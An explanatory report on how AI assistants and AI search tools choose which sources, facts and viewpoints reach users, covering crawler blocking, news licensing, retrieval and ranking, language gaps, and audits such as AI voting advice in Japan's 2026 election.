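# How AI assistants select information, what users do not see, and whether disclosure helps

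## From a list of links to a single answer

An AI assistant is a chatbot, AI search tool or AI research tool that answers questions in its own words, often after searching the web. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others include Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews that Google places above its ordinary search results. To write a few paragraphs, an assistant has to pick a few sources, facts and viewpoints from a much larger set. The user does not see the rest. An answer can therefore mislead by what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true, and users will find this hard to notice.

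Search engines also select information. A page of Google results shows about ten links, in an order set by Google's software, and few people look past the first page. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which over 97% of clicks fell on that page. But the list lets users see part of the selection. Someone who wants to know whether a supplement helps with sleep might see links to a health agency, a shop, a newspaper and a forum, and choose one or two to open. The titles alone may show that sellers are more enthusiastic about the supplement than the people who test it.

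An assistant searches and compares sources out of the user's sight. *Answer-Reconstruction Search Density* (2026), a paper on how much searching a chatbot's answer replaces, gives the example of a product recommendation. One reply can include criteria, alternatives, prices, maintenance advice and caveats that the user would otherwise have gathered through a string of searches, comparing sources and deciding when to stop. According to *Seeing to Think* (2026), a study of how chatbots display their sources, merging several sources into a single narrative can obscure uncertainty and disagreement while making the account seem more coherent.

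Computer scientists saw the trade-off before the current chatbots existed. Martin Potthast of Leipzig University called it "the dilemma of the direct answer" in a talk summarised in *Conversational Search* (2020), the report of a research seminar. Users gain speed and convenience, but they risk getting errors and having fewer hypotheses to choose between. Potthast noted that voice assistants usually give no sign that other answers exist, and that users seemed to find the convenience worth the risk.

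Most assistants that search the web link to sources, but few readers follow the links. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025 for the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI Overview, against 15% on pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview, against 16% of pages without. These data are observational, and Overviews may simply appear more often for questions that can be answered in a sentence. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but these adjustments can't capture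 how much somebody wanted to know. The researchers also fetched the results pages in April, after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an Overview in between.

People leave ChatGPT for other sites even less often than they leave Google. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. A visit to an outside site accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Part of that gap exists because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that don't require a website, such as drafting a letter. Still, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT made no recorded visit from it to an outside site in those ten months.

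People describe themselves as more diligent when asked about their habits. In a survey for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of all respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so the 4% represents roughly four in ten of those users. News readers may well check sources more often than people looking for a recipe, or they may overestimate how often they check.

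People who no longer see the alternatives are not always worse informed. In the tests by Grossman and colleagues, AI Overviews came with about nine sources on average, so someone who would otherwise have read only the top link may get a wider view from the summary. Whether they do depends on how Google's system chose those sources and what it included from them in the summary.

### The five stages of selection

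Information can be lost at each of five stages, starting with access to sources. AI companies and search engines collect web pages with programs called crawlers, and a site can ask them to stay out. When a user asks a question, the assistant turns it into one or more queries and fetches candidate pages or passages, a step engineers call retrieval. The candidates are then ranked, which determines which ones the model reads. At the citation stage, the assistant names or links to sources in the answer, but not necessarily every page the model read. At the writing stage, it includes only some of the facts and views in those pages. In practice, an assistant may write and cite at the same time, or search again halfway through.

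An assistant can also skip the search and answer from its training alone. Shi and colleagues point out that only some ChatGPT sessions involve web retrieval. Often this does no harm. Users don't need a source for the letters of the English alphabet, one of the requests that Grossman and colleagues set aside because the reply cited no sources. It matters more on a disputed question, because the selection already happened when the training texts were chosen and when later training shaped how the model answers, and the user has no list of pages to check the answer against.

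### Selection effects, omissions and baselines

A selection effect is a difference between what the available evidence would suggest and what the part shown to the user suggests. Suppose researchers have run ten sound trials of a sleep supplement, all about the same size. Three found that people slept longer and seven found no difference. A user asks an assistant whether the supplement works, and it describes only the three, with correct dates and numbers and working links. A fact-checker checking each line would find no errors, but the user would come away believing that the trials favour the supplement, when taken together they do not.

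The fault in this answer is an omission, meaning a relevant fact or viewpoint that was available but left out. Following the links to the three real trials only confirms what the answer said. If the assistant had instead fabricated an eleventh trial, a reader could have caught it by looking for the trial.

Every answer leaves out nearly everything, so an assistant cannot be faulted merely for selecting. A reply that described all ten trials in full would still skip the animal studies and the manufacturer's history, and it would already be too long for a user who wanted a yes or a no. The important questions are which selections are skewed, for whom, and against what baseline. It is easy to forget to ask for whom. An answer about a medicine that omits the warning for pregnant women does most readers no harm but may seriously mislead a few.

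A baseline is the set of sources or views against which somebody judges a selection as skewed. In the invented example, the baseline is ten equally good trials. Only three of them favour the supplement, but the answer uses just those three, so the skew is easy to see. Real questions are rarely this simple. If the seven negative trials were tiny and badly run, an answer based on the other three might be the better account. On a political question, the baseline could be the balance of expert opinion, the balance of public opinion or the range of views that reasonable people hold, and the same answer might be skewed against one of these but not another.

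Researchers often use ordinary Google results as the baseline because they are easy to collect. Grossman and colleagues put 11,500 queries to Google and to Gemini and compared the sources returned. Their main measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. AI Overviews and the ordinary results below them scored 0.18 on average. With about nine sources on each list, that is roughly three in common.

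*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) counted differently and also found an overlap of less than half between the links in AI Overviews and Google's top ten. It concluded, favourably, that AI search broadens the set of sources, while Grossman and colleagues pointed to a loss because the AI systems relied less on government and educational sites. Both can be right. Google's top ten is itself the output of a ranking system, so a low overlap shows that the two systems select differently, but it does not show which of them is skewed, if either is.

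An assistant's answer can favour one side without anyone intending it. If the journals that published the seven negative trials block crawlers and the supplement's makers allow them, the answer will favour the supplement. The skew is deliberate when a company instructs its assistant to favour its own products, or when a seller writes pages for assistants to pick up. The reader may get the same paragraph in either case. But an accidental skew doesn't change in response to engineers looking for it, whereas someone who profits from a skew has a reason to work around their fix.

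### Gatekeeping, filter bubbles and search neutrality

People worried about unseen selection long before AI. Media researchers use the word gatekeeping for editors' decisions about which events reach the public. *AI's got news for you*, a report by the British think tank IPPR, applies the idea to assistants, describing AI companies as "making invisible editorial choices". Newspapers are easier to check, because a printed edition is the same for all its readers and anyone can compare two papers. An assistant writes a new answer to each question, and Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews changed their sources between two runs of the same query more than ordinary search results did. Outsiders therefore depend on audits, studies that put many set questions to a system and record what it returns.

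The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term filter bubble around 2010 for what happens when search results and news feeds, personalised from people's past behaviour, show them mostly what they already like or believe. In Pariser's example, two friends searched Google for "BP", and one got investment news about the oil company while the other got news of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Later evidence for filter bubbles is weaker than the term's fame suggests. Journalists who ran similar small tests found that different people got nearly the same results. Researchers who examined the browsing of 50,000 American news readers in 2013 found that search and social media added somewhat to political segregation, but that people read most of their news by visiting mainstream sites directly. Selection can skew what people see even without personalisation. An assistant could give everybody the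 same skewed answer, and users could not then detect the skew by comparing their answers.

Search neutrality is the principle that a search engine should have no editorial policy except to return comprehensive, impartial results based solely on relevance. Adam Raff, whose product-comparison site Foundem had lost much of its traffic from Google, argued for it in *The New York Times* in 2009. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated complaints that Google favoured its own services, and ended that part of its inquiry in 2013 without filing a formal complaint. Opponents of the principle replied that relevance is itself a preference, because any ranking favours some pages over others, and that people return to a search engine because they like how it ranks pages. This is an earlier form of the baseline problem. The order of results can still matter a good deal. In experiments, rearranging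 search results shifted undecided voters' preferences.

### How many people use AI assistants

Many people now use AI assistants to look things up, but few use them to follow the news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey across six countries in which 51% of respondents use AI every week. In the week before the survey, 38% had used it to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. They researched topics (24%), sought advice (20%) and asked factual questions (18%). Only 9% used it for news, though that share has tripled in two years. Speed is the main attraction. Asked why they use AI, 64% said they get answers faster and more easily, and 21% said they get more reliable information from it than elsewhere.

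American figures look similar. Pew found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*. Far fewer use them for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% do so at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do and 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Worldwide, the Reuters Institute found that 17% of its youngest age group and 5% of its oldest use chatbots for news weekly.

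Many more people see AI answers without having asked for them. In August 2026, 77% of US adults said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, perhaps because the summaries have spread, people notice them more, or both. The summaries are especially common for political queries, where a skewed selection could do harm. Grossman and colleagues got an AI Overview for 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries and for 93.8% of political ones.

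Assistants also replace some searches on search engines. Shi and colleagues found that households' searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly after they started using ChatGPT, then fell by about 39% of the earlier average after 20 to 30 weeks. OpenAI says that ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five on Google. Free Press Journal notes in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two.

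On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine", which brings it under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Euronews's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's reported figure was 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

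## Which sources an assistant can reach

A source can be unavailable to an assistant before anyone asks a question. Its owner may block AI companies' crawlers or put its articles behind a paywall. It may be missing from the search system's index, the stored copy of the web where the system looks up pages. It may also be in a language that the system covers poorly. The assistant will then leave the source out, however well it ranks and summarises the others, and the answer usually won't show that anything is missing.

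### Blocking crawlers

Website owners use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, by name, which pages to leave alone. A crawler's operator can ignore the file, so some owners also set their servers to refuse requests from crawlers they recognise.

One company may run several crawlers for different purposes. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training text, OAI-SearchBot for search in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT-User to open pages in response to users' requests. A site that blocks only GPTBot can still appear in ChatGPT's search results. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each visit. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, says much the same about its own bot for user requests, and that Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, says all three of its bots follow robots.txt.

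News publishers block crawlers far more often than retailers do. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that roughly 75% of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, starting in mid-2023, compared with less than 10% of the top retailers. When an assistant repeats a newspaper's story, the newspaper may lose a reader and the advertising or subscription income that reader would have brought, whereas a retailer gains from having its prices repeated.

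Unreliable news sites are less likely than reputable ones to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the reputable sites kept adding restrictions, while the misinformation sites hardly changed theirs. An assistant that obeys every robots.txt file therefore probably chooses from a worse pool of news than a person with a browser does. Good ranking can offset this by pushing unreliable sites down, but they make up a larger share of the sites to be ranked.

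Blocking a crawler does not always keep an assistant from citing a page. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) checked the robots.txt files behind pages that assistants had cited. Of the pages ChatGPT cited, 7.1% disallowed OAI-SearchBot, and of those Gemini cited, 19.9% disallowed Googlebot, Google's main crawler. Some owners may have added the block after the assistant had collected the page. Other owners unintentionally make their pages harder to read. On 11.5% of the pages, the main text appeared only after the browser had run JavaScript, and Gemini cited such pages about 11% less than other pages on the same website.

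### The BBC in British news answers

The BBC blocks AI crawlers, and whether a British user sees its journalism in an answer depends on which assistant they ask. In *Revealed* (January 2026), the think tank IPPR tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity with 100 news queries and analysed more than 2,500 links. The BBC was a source for 52.5% of the AI Overviews, 36% of Perplexity's answers, and none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's.

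These differences match what each company lets publishers refuse and how strictly it honours the refusal. In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI said it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News not to have their content in ChatGPT's responses. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands led by BBC* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google let publishers opt out of Gemini without affecting their place in its search results, but that at the time of the test they could not opt out of AI Overviews on the same terms. Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around robots.txt, and the BBC had threatened to sue. Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt but also works with outside companies that crawl for it, and that it had updated its agreements with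 them.

IPPR's test was small. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the queries, and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of them. But all four tools got the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a gap as large as the one between 0 and 52.5%. Together with OpenAI's statement, the gap is good evidence that the block caused the BBC's absence from ChatGPT.

An assistant can sometimes give the facts an outlet reported without citing that outlet. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC stories. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and still got 90.4% right, presumably because other outlets had reported the same events. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses and got 95.0% right. Suzgun and colleagues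 suspect that Grok's crawling is more permissive. They mention a report by the security company DataDome that asking Grok to open one page produced 16 requests from 12 internet addresses, none of which identified itself as xAI's. Questions about names and figures are an easy test, because other outlets can readily supply details such as the number of dead in an accident. Those outlets are less likely to supply the BBC's own interviews or its judgement of which facts matter.

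Google has since offered an opt-out from AI Overviews, but few publishers seem to have wanted it. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) compared how often AI Overviews cited publishers and news sites before and after August 31, focusing on those that already block Google-Extended, the name Google gives sites for refusing some AI uses of their pages. If many of these publishers had left, their citation rate should have dropped, but it rose by about one percentage point relative to sites that block no AI crawlers. Among the 3,014 publishers and news sites that had written the block by hand, perhaps the most determined, there was no clear change. These publishers may object to AI companies using their work but still want to appear where readers are looking. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites research in which large publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost traffic.

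### Paywalls and licensing deals

A paywall limits what crawlers can read, much as a block does. A crawler without a subscription may get only the headline and a few opening lines, which is enough for an assistant to link to the article but not to report its details. *The new gatekeepers*, the German communications agency Fink & Fuchs' account of a study of AI sources, attributes the visibility of some often-cited German outlets partly to their being free to read.

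Other publishers sell access to AI companies. OpenAI pays the Guardian for short summaries and extracts in ChatGPT, which credits the newspaper. In IPPR's test, the Guardian was a source for 58% of ChatGPT's answers, well ahead of any other outlet. The Telegraph was cited in 4% and the Daily Mail in none. The Financial Times, which Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says* also names as licensed, came fourth. These results could mean that ChatGPT favours OpenAI's business partners, but they don't prove it.

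IPPR's own figures give reason for doubt, because the Guardian also appeared in 53% of the answers from Gemini, which is made by Google, not OpenAI. Tobitt reports that the Guardian received 37% of Gemini's links to publishers, compared with 27% of ChatGPT's. The Guardian is a large English-language newspaper with a free-to-read website, so an assistant might well cite it often without any contract.

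AI companies also tend to sign deals with the outlets that an assistant would probably cite anyway. Buttle (2025), in *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate*, observes that the deals mostly go to large, premium, English-language titles. Comparing licensed with unlicensed outlets therefore means comparing mostly big outlets with mostly small ones. A licence also normally gives the AI company permission to use the outlet's articles. If licensed outlets do well only because the assistant can read them, an unlicensed rival could catch up by unblocking the assistant, but that would not be enough if OpenAI ranks its partners higher. Citation counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

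*ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, a German study, compared the sources ChatGPT cited for news questions on its website and through its API, which lets other software send it questions. The Decoder reports that the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks. Two titles owned by Axel Springer, a German publisher with an OpenAI licence, made up about 13% of references on the website and 2% through the API. One of them, *Die Welt*, was the top source on the website and 61st through the API. The newspaper's size and quality were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

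However, the website cited established media more in general. German public broadcasters made up 34.6% of sources on the website and 12.2% in the API, nearly a threefold difference, while Axel Springer's share was over six times as high on the website. Some preference for a licensed partner could explain these numbers, but so could a different search system behind the website. OpenAI has not explained the gap. A stronger test would track citations of outlets before and after their deals, and compare them with citations of similar outlets that signed no deals over the same months.

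### Search indexes and training data

Assistants also differ in where they search. The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search* reports that Google's AI Overviews and OpenAI's search systems both draw on quite different sources from Google's ordinary results. A publisher can be easy to find in one index and nearly absent from another, even if it hasn't blocked any crawlers. Users rarely know which index their assistant searches.

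An assistant that answers without searching relies on its training data, so blocking crawlers affects it more slowly. A page that GPTBot collected before the site's owner blocked the crawler may still shape answers years later. *When Search Eats the Web* cites earlier findings that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, against about 10% of the top million. It also cites evidence that these restrictions do little harm to a model's general knowledge but weaken its knowledge of specialised subjects when the major publishers in those subjects opt out. This is unsurprising, since thousands of sites give the boiling point of water, while perhaps only three trade journals cover a particular branch of shipping insurance.

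Training affects answers even to questions about this morning's news. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, the chatbots still answered 51–61% of the questions about the US and Canada correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among five options, though the events had happened after their training ended. Their training data had covered the people and places involved, and they could often infer the rest. Training therefore also influences how an assistant interprets what it retrieves, and it is hard to tell from an answer whether training or the retrieved text shaped it.

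### Voting advice in Japan's 2026 election

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, ran into this difficulty when they studied voting advice before Japan's Lower House election of February 8, 2026. Japanese voters cast one of their ballots for a party, and eleven parties were competing. The researchers invented voters who varied by sex, region and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Most also named one policy as the most important and gave a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on it. Each asked in Japanese which party to vote for, and the assistant had to put a single party's name on the first line. Over the last week of the campaign, the researchers sent 36,300 queries to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, counting Grok with and without access to X posts as two models.

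When the invented voter stated no opinion, the models recommended the Japanese Communist Party between 0 and 7.3% of the time. When the voter opposed changing the constitution, that share rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Left-leaning opinions on defence spending and corporate donations had similar effects. But the models recommended the party hardly more often to voters who wanted a lower consumption tax than to voters with no stated opinion, although the party wanted to cut the tax permanently or abolish it.

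Agreement on policy cannot fully explain the recommendations. On every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party, most often the Social Democrats, took the same one. When the *Yomiuri* newspaper asked whether Japan should strengthen ties with China, the Social Democrats agreed and the Communists chose "neither". Yet GPT-5 Mini became 60 points more likely to recommend the Communists when a voter wanted closer cooperation with China.

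Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to access. The Communist Party's website, including its newspaper *Shimbun Akahata*, is open to all. The newspaper has a masthead and signed editorials like any other. Major Japanese newspapers block AI crawlers, and two of them, *Asahi* and *Nikkei*, have sued Perplexity, as Hall recounts in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. In most of the models, the party's site was among the most cited. In a separate test, models asked to sort web addresses into news media and public relations often classified *Akahata* as news. Miyazaki and Hall concede that this is not clearly a mistake, because the paper does publish news. But a model that classifies it with *Nikkei* may not account for its party ownership.

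The citations only partly support the idea that a shortage of newspapers pushed models towards the Communists. GPT-5 Mini did rely on party websites, mainly the Communists'. They were the leading type of source in 42.2% of its responses, against 12.9% for national newspapers. For Grok without X, national newspapers led in 48.0% of responses, and *Nikkei* was the most cited site. If a shortage of newspapers were the cause, Grok should have been less affected, but on the constitution it moved by 97 points and GPT-5 Mini by 66. Grok may have retrieved little more than headlines from paywalled articles, so its links could overstate how much journalism it used.

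Giving Grok access to X greatly changed the sources it cited but had little effect on which parties it recommended. X became its most cited site, with over 6,000 links, while the Communists' share of recommendations fell by one point and no party gained more than two points.

The most direct test came after the election, on March 11, when Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment on four of the models with web search on and off. With search off, a model cannot open *Akahata* or be blocked by *Nikkei*. All four still steered left-leaning voters towards the Communists. The effect was as strong as before or slightly stronger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, but much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six days later they tested newer, more powerful models. Averaged over all the issues, a left-leaning opinion raised GPT-5.4's likelihood of naming the Communists by 56 percentage points with search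 and 60 without. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 43 and 42. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every question without search, so it cannot be compared.

The sources a model can reach when it is asked a question are therefore not the whole cause, though they probably add to the effect in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Access could also have mattered earlier, if the models' training data contained many pages from the party's open site and few from the newspapers, but Miyazaki and Hall could not inspect that data. The form of the question may also have exaggerated the result. When three parties fit a voter equally well and the model may name only one, a slight lean towards the best known could produce the same name almost every time. The 98-point swing shows that the model chose consistently, but its sources may have been less unbalanced than that figure suggests.

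The publishers' dilemma remains even if the explanation is only partly right. Hall suggests licences or structured feeds for newspapers, and a standard format for party positions that assistants could read on equal terms. European voting-advice websites have long compiled positions this way.

### Why answers in Hindi were worse

A source's language can keep an assistant from reaching it, even when the owner would allow crawling. Over 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues wrote 2,100 questions from the day's stories on six BBC services and gave them to six chatbots with web search on. Each question had five answer options and was in the language of the story. The chatbots averaged 79.3% on Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% on English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. All six scored lowest on Hindi. In a single-day check without answer options, overall accuracy fell by 16 to 17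 points, so all of these scores overstate the chatbots' accuracy, but the chatbots ranked in the same order.

The chatbots write fluent Hindi, and Suzgun and colleagues attribute their errors to retrieval. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives an example in which a BBC Hindi article reported that Indian sailors made up 7% of the world's merchant crews. A chatbot found an English-language industry site with the widely repeated figure of 10–12%, and answered 10%. It reported that source correctly, but the question was about the BBC article. Across all languages, 71.5% of errors came from finding nothing useful or finding a related source with different details.

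For questions in Hindi, English Wikipedia was the most cited website, but it received only 3.1% of citations. Aaj Tak, the leading outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi, received 2.2%. English Wikipedia was also among the top three sources for Arabic, Russian and Turkish, where accuracy was close to that in English, so reliance on English pages can't by itself explain the accuracy gap between Hindi and English.

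Comparing results with and without search gives better evidence that retrieval is at fault. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy by 31 points on the US and Canadian questions, but by only 15 points, from about 60%, on the Hindi questions. The model did roughly as well in both languages from training alone and fell behind in Hindi once it could search. Poor indexing of pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, would explain this, as would trouble matching Indian names across alphabets.

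Language doesn't explain the whole gap. BBC Hindi runs more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots handled badly in every language. Hindi still trailed, though, when only education stories were compared. All the queries also came from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust results to location, so the same question sent from India might have brought up more Hindi pages and a better answer.

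## How an assistant searches, ranks and cites

Most pages an assistant can reach never get into an answer. AI companies publish few details of how their systems search, rank and cite, but the general design is well known from research on retrieval. Audits of the products also show some of what each step leaves out.

### Writing the search queries

An assistant first decides whether to search, and how often it searches depends on the product and the question. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 answers that people received in March and April 2025 from search-enabled models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. For 15.6% of the answers, the logs showed no page visits. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) sent 602 prompts to ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity, and each product searched in more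 than 98% of cases.

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found that ChatGPT searched much less in a small sample of real requests. It ran a search for 18 of the 23 commercial requests but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, a company that tracks how often brands appear in AI answers, and the sample covers only law, technology, travel and beauty. If the pattern holds more widely, people who ask about a subject rather than a purchase will often get an answer from the model's training alone.

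When an assistant does search, it writes its own queries. In Tannenbaum's sample, 20 requests led to 42 queries, 39 of them commercial. Both informational requests that triggered a search were turned into commercial queries. Two cases prove little, but they illustrate how information can be lost before any ranking takes place. If a user asks whether a supplement helps people sleep and the assistant searches for "best sleep supplements", the search engine will mostly return shops and buying guides. It will probably miss trials of the supplement, even if they are online and open to crawlers.

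A query can also reflect the answer the model was already likely to give. In a larger dataset of 34,960 GPT and Gemini answers, Tannenbaum recorded how often an answer mentioned a brand that the user had not named. GPT mentioned the brand 2.8% of the time when neither the brand nor its website appeared in the recorded search, and 49.0% of the time when GPT cited the brand's website. When GPT had also put the brand's name in its queries, it mentioned the brand 91.4% of the time. The searches may have found good evidence for the brand, or training may have made the brand a likely answer before the search began. In the second case, GPT was mostly collecting pages about a brand it was already likely to mention, and competitors had little chance of appearing.

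The user's wording affects the results too. Grossman and colleagues found that minor edits to a query changed the sources of Google's AI Overviews more than they changed ordinary search results. Two people who want to know the same thing may therefore get answers from different pages because one typed a question and the other typed keywords.

Some assistants store details about a user from earlier conversations and can add them to a query. A question about restaurants might become a search for vegan restaurants in the user's city. This is usually helpful, but the user may not realise that the search was narrower than the question. On political subjects, stored details could also skew the choice of news. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar kind of personalisation by telling three models that the reader was rich or poor,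 male or female, young or old, and left-wing or right-wing. The overall differences between the models' news sources and those of Google News persisted. However, months of stored conversations might have a stronger influence than a one-line description.

### Scoring, reranking and cutting

The search system then has to find candidates for each query. An old method counts the words that a query and a page share, and gives more weight to rare words. Many newer systems also use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system compares the query's list *q* with a passage's list *d* by cosine similarity:

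$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space. Dividing by it keeps a passage from scoring higher just because its numbers are larger. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

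Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for how much the text is about sleep and one for how much it is about supplements. A query about supplements for sleep might be (1, 1). A passage that covers both equally, (2, 2), scores 4 ÷ (1.41 × 2.83), or 1. A passage mainly about sleep, (3, 1), scores 4 ÷ (1.41 × 3.16), or about 0.89. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning.

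The formula does not measure whether a passage is true. A seller's page and a report of a clinical trial can both score close to 1, because both are about the supplement and sleep. The seller's page may even score higher because it repeats the words customers use, while the trial report uses the compound's chemical name and the term "sleep-onset latency". Embeddings handle these differences in vocabulary better than word counts do, but they still miss some relevant passages. A company that wants reliable sources to rank higher has to add other signals, such as how many reputable sites link to a page.

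Many systems then rerank the best candidates with a slower model that reads the query and the passage together. This can reveal that a passage mentions the supplement only in passing. Because the model is slow, it may rerank only the first hundred or so candidates, which leaves out a good page that came 300th. If it scores each passage separately, the top results can also become repetitive. Five newspapers that print the same news agency's report will get similar scores and may take five places near the top, while a single study with a conflicting result takes one at most.

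Finally, the system cuts the list to what the model can process quickly and cheaply, often passing on extracts instead of whole pages. The extract from a top-ranked paper can omit a paragraph near the end that explains why the result may not apply to older patients. The model then cannot mention that caveat, and it may also leave out caveats it did receive when it writes the answer.

A page that closely matches the question may still not be cited. Tannenbaum used a word-matching score to compare 199 prompts with the 275 pages of one organisation's website. When a random prompt for which Gemini cited the site was paired with a random prompt for which it didn't, the site matched the cited prompt better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT the figure was 55%. The true relationship may be stronger, because word matching misses synonyms and Aiso collected the site's pages more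 than two months after it recorded the answers. Even so, much of the variation in citations could come from other influences, including the site's reputation, the search index and competing pages.

### Whether models favour reliable sources

A model could make up for poor ranking by giving little weight to passages from unreliable sites. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. The paper defines information discernment as changing an answer more when a source is reliable, and more when the new claim is closer to the truth than the model's own answer. Most of the 299 American users surveyed agreed that an assistant should behave this way.

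The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. After each answer, they told the model that a named news site gave a certain figure, and asked for its answer again. The site's figure ranged from one third of the true value to three times the true value. The 132 sites varied in popularity and reliability, and the researchers assigned figures to sites independently of either, so they could measure the effect of the source's name alone over nearly 670,000 trials.

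How far the models shifted their answers was barely related to a site's reliability or popularity. The correlation was 0.03 for reliability and 0.07 for popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When two sites of different reliability gave the same figure, the models shifted more for the more reliable one in about 51% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance.

When GPT-5's first answer was right and the site's figure was wrong, it kept its answer 92% of the time. Larger and newer models were better at rejecting false claims, but no better at distinguishing reliable from unreliable sources. Models seem to check a claim against what they learned in training. This works least well on the subjects their training covered least, where a search would be most useful. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models made the best use of outside claims on the question sets they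 already answered most accurately.

Missing information about the sites explains only part of this. When the researchers asked the models to rate each site, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with a score combining several expert ratings. The models therefore had some information about which sites were reliable but mostly did not use it. Asking for a rating before the second answer raised the effect of reliability from 0.03 to 0.09.

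Unlike in a real search, the models in this experiment received a bare number, without a surrounding article or other sources to compare it with. Telling two of the models that the number came from a web search made little difference, but that isn't the same as reading ten retrieved passages. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so later ones may do better. Ashkinaze and colleagues also did not vary how closely a source matched the question, so their results don't show whether a model that is reading its sources would choose a relevant page over a reliable one. The results do suggest that a model won't reliably discount a bad source that the search system has let through, which makes the ranking more important.

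### Five models and the 2026 Senate races

Answers about the US Senate elections of November 2026 show how much these choices can differ. On each of the 18 days before the vote, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models the same question about each of the 35 races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five a day for each model and race. The question was open-ended, so each model had to choose whether to cover voting procedures, the candidates' positions or who was ahead.

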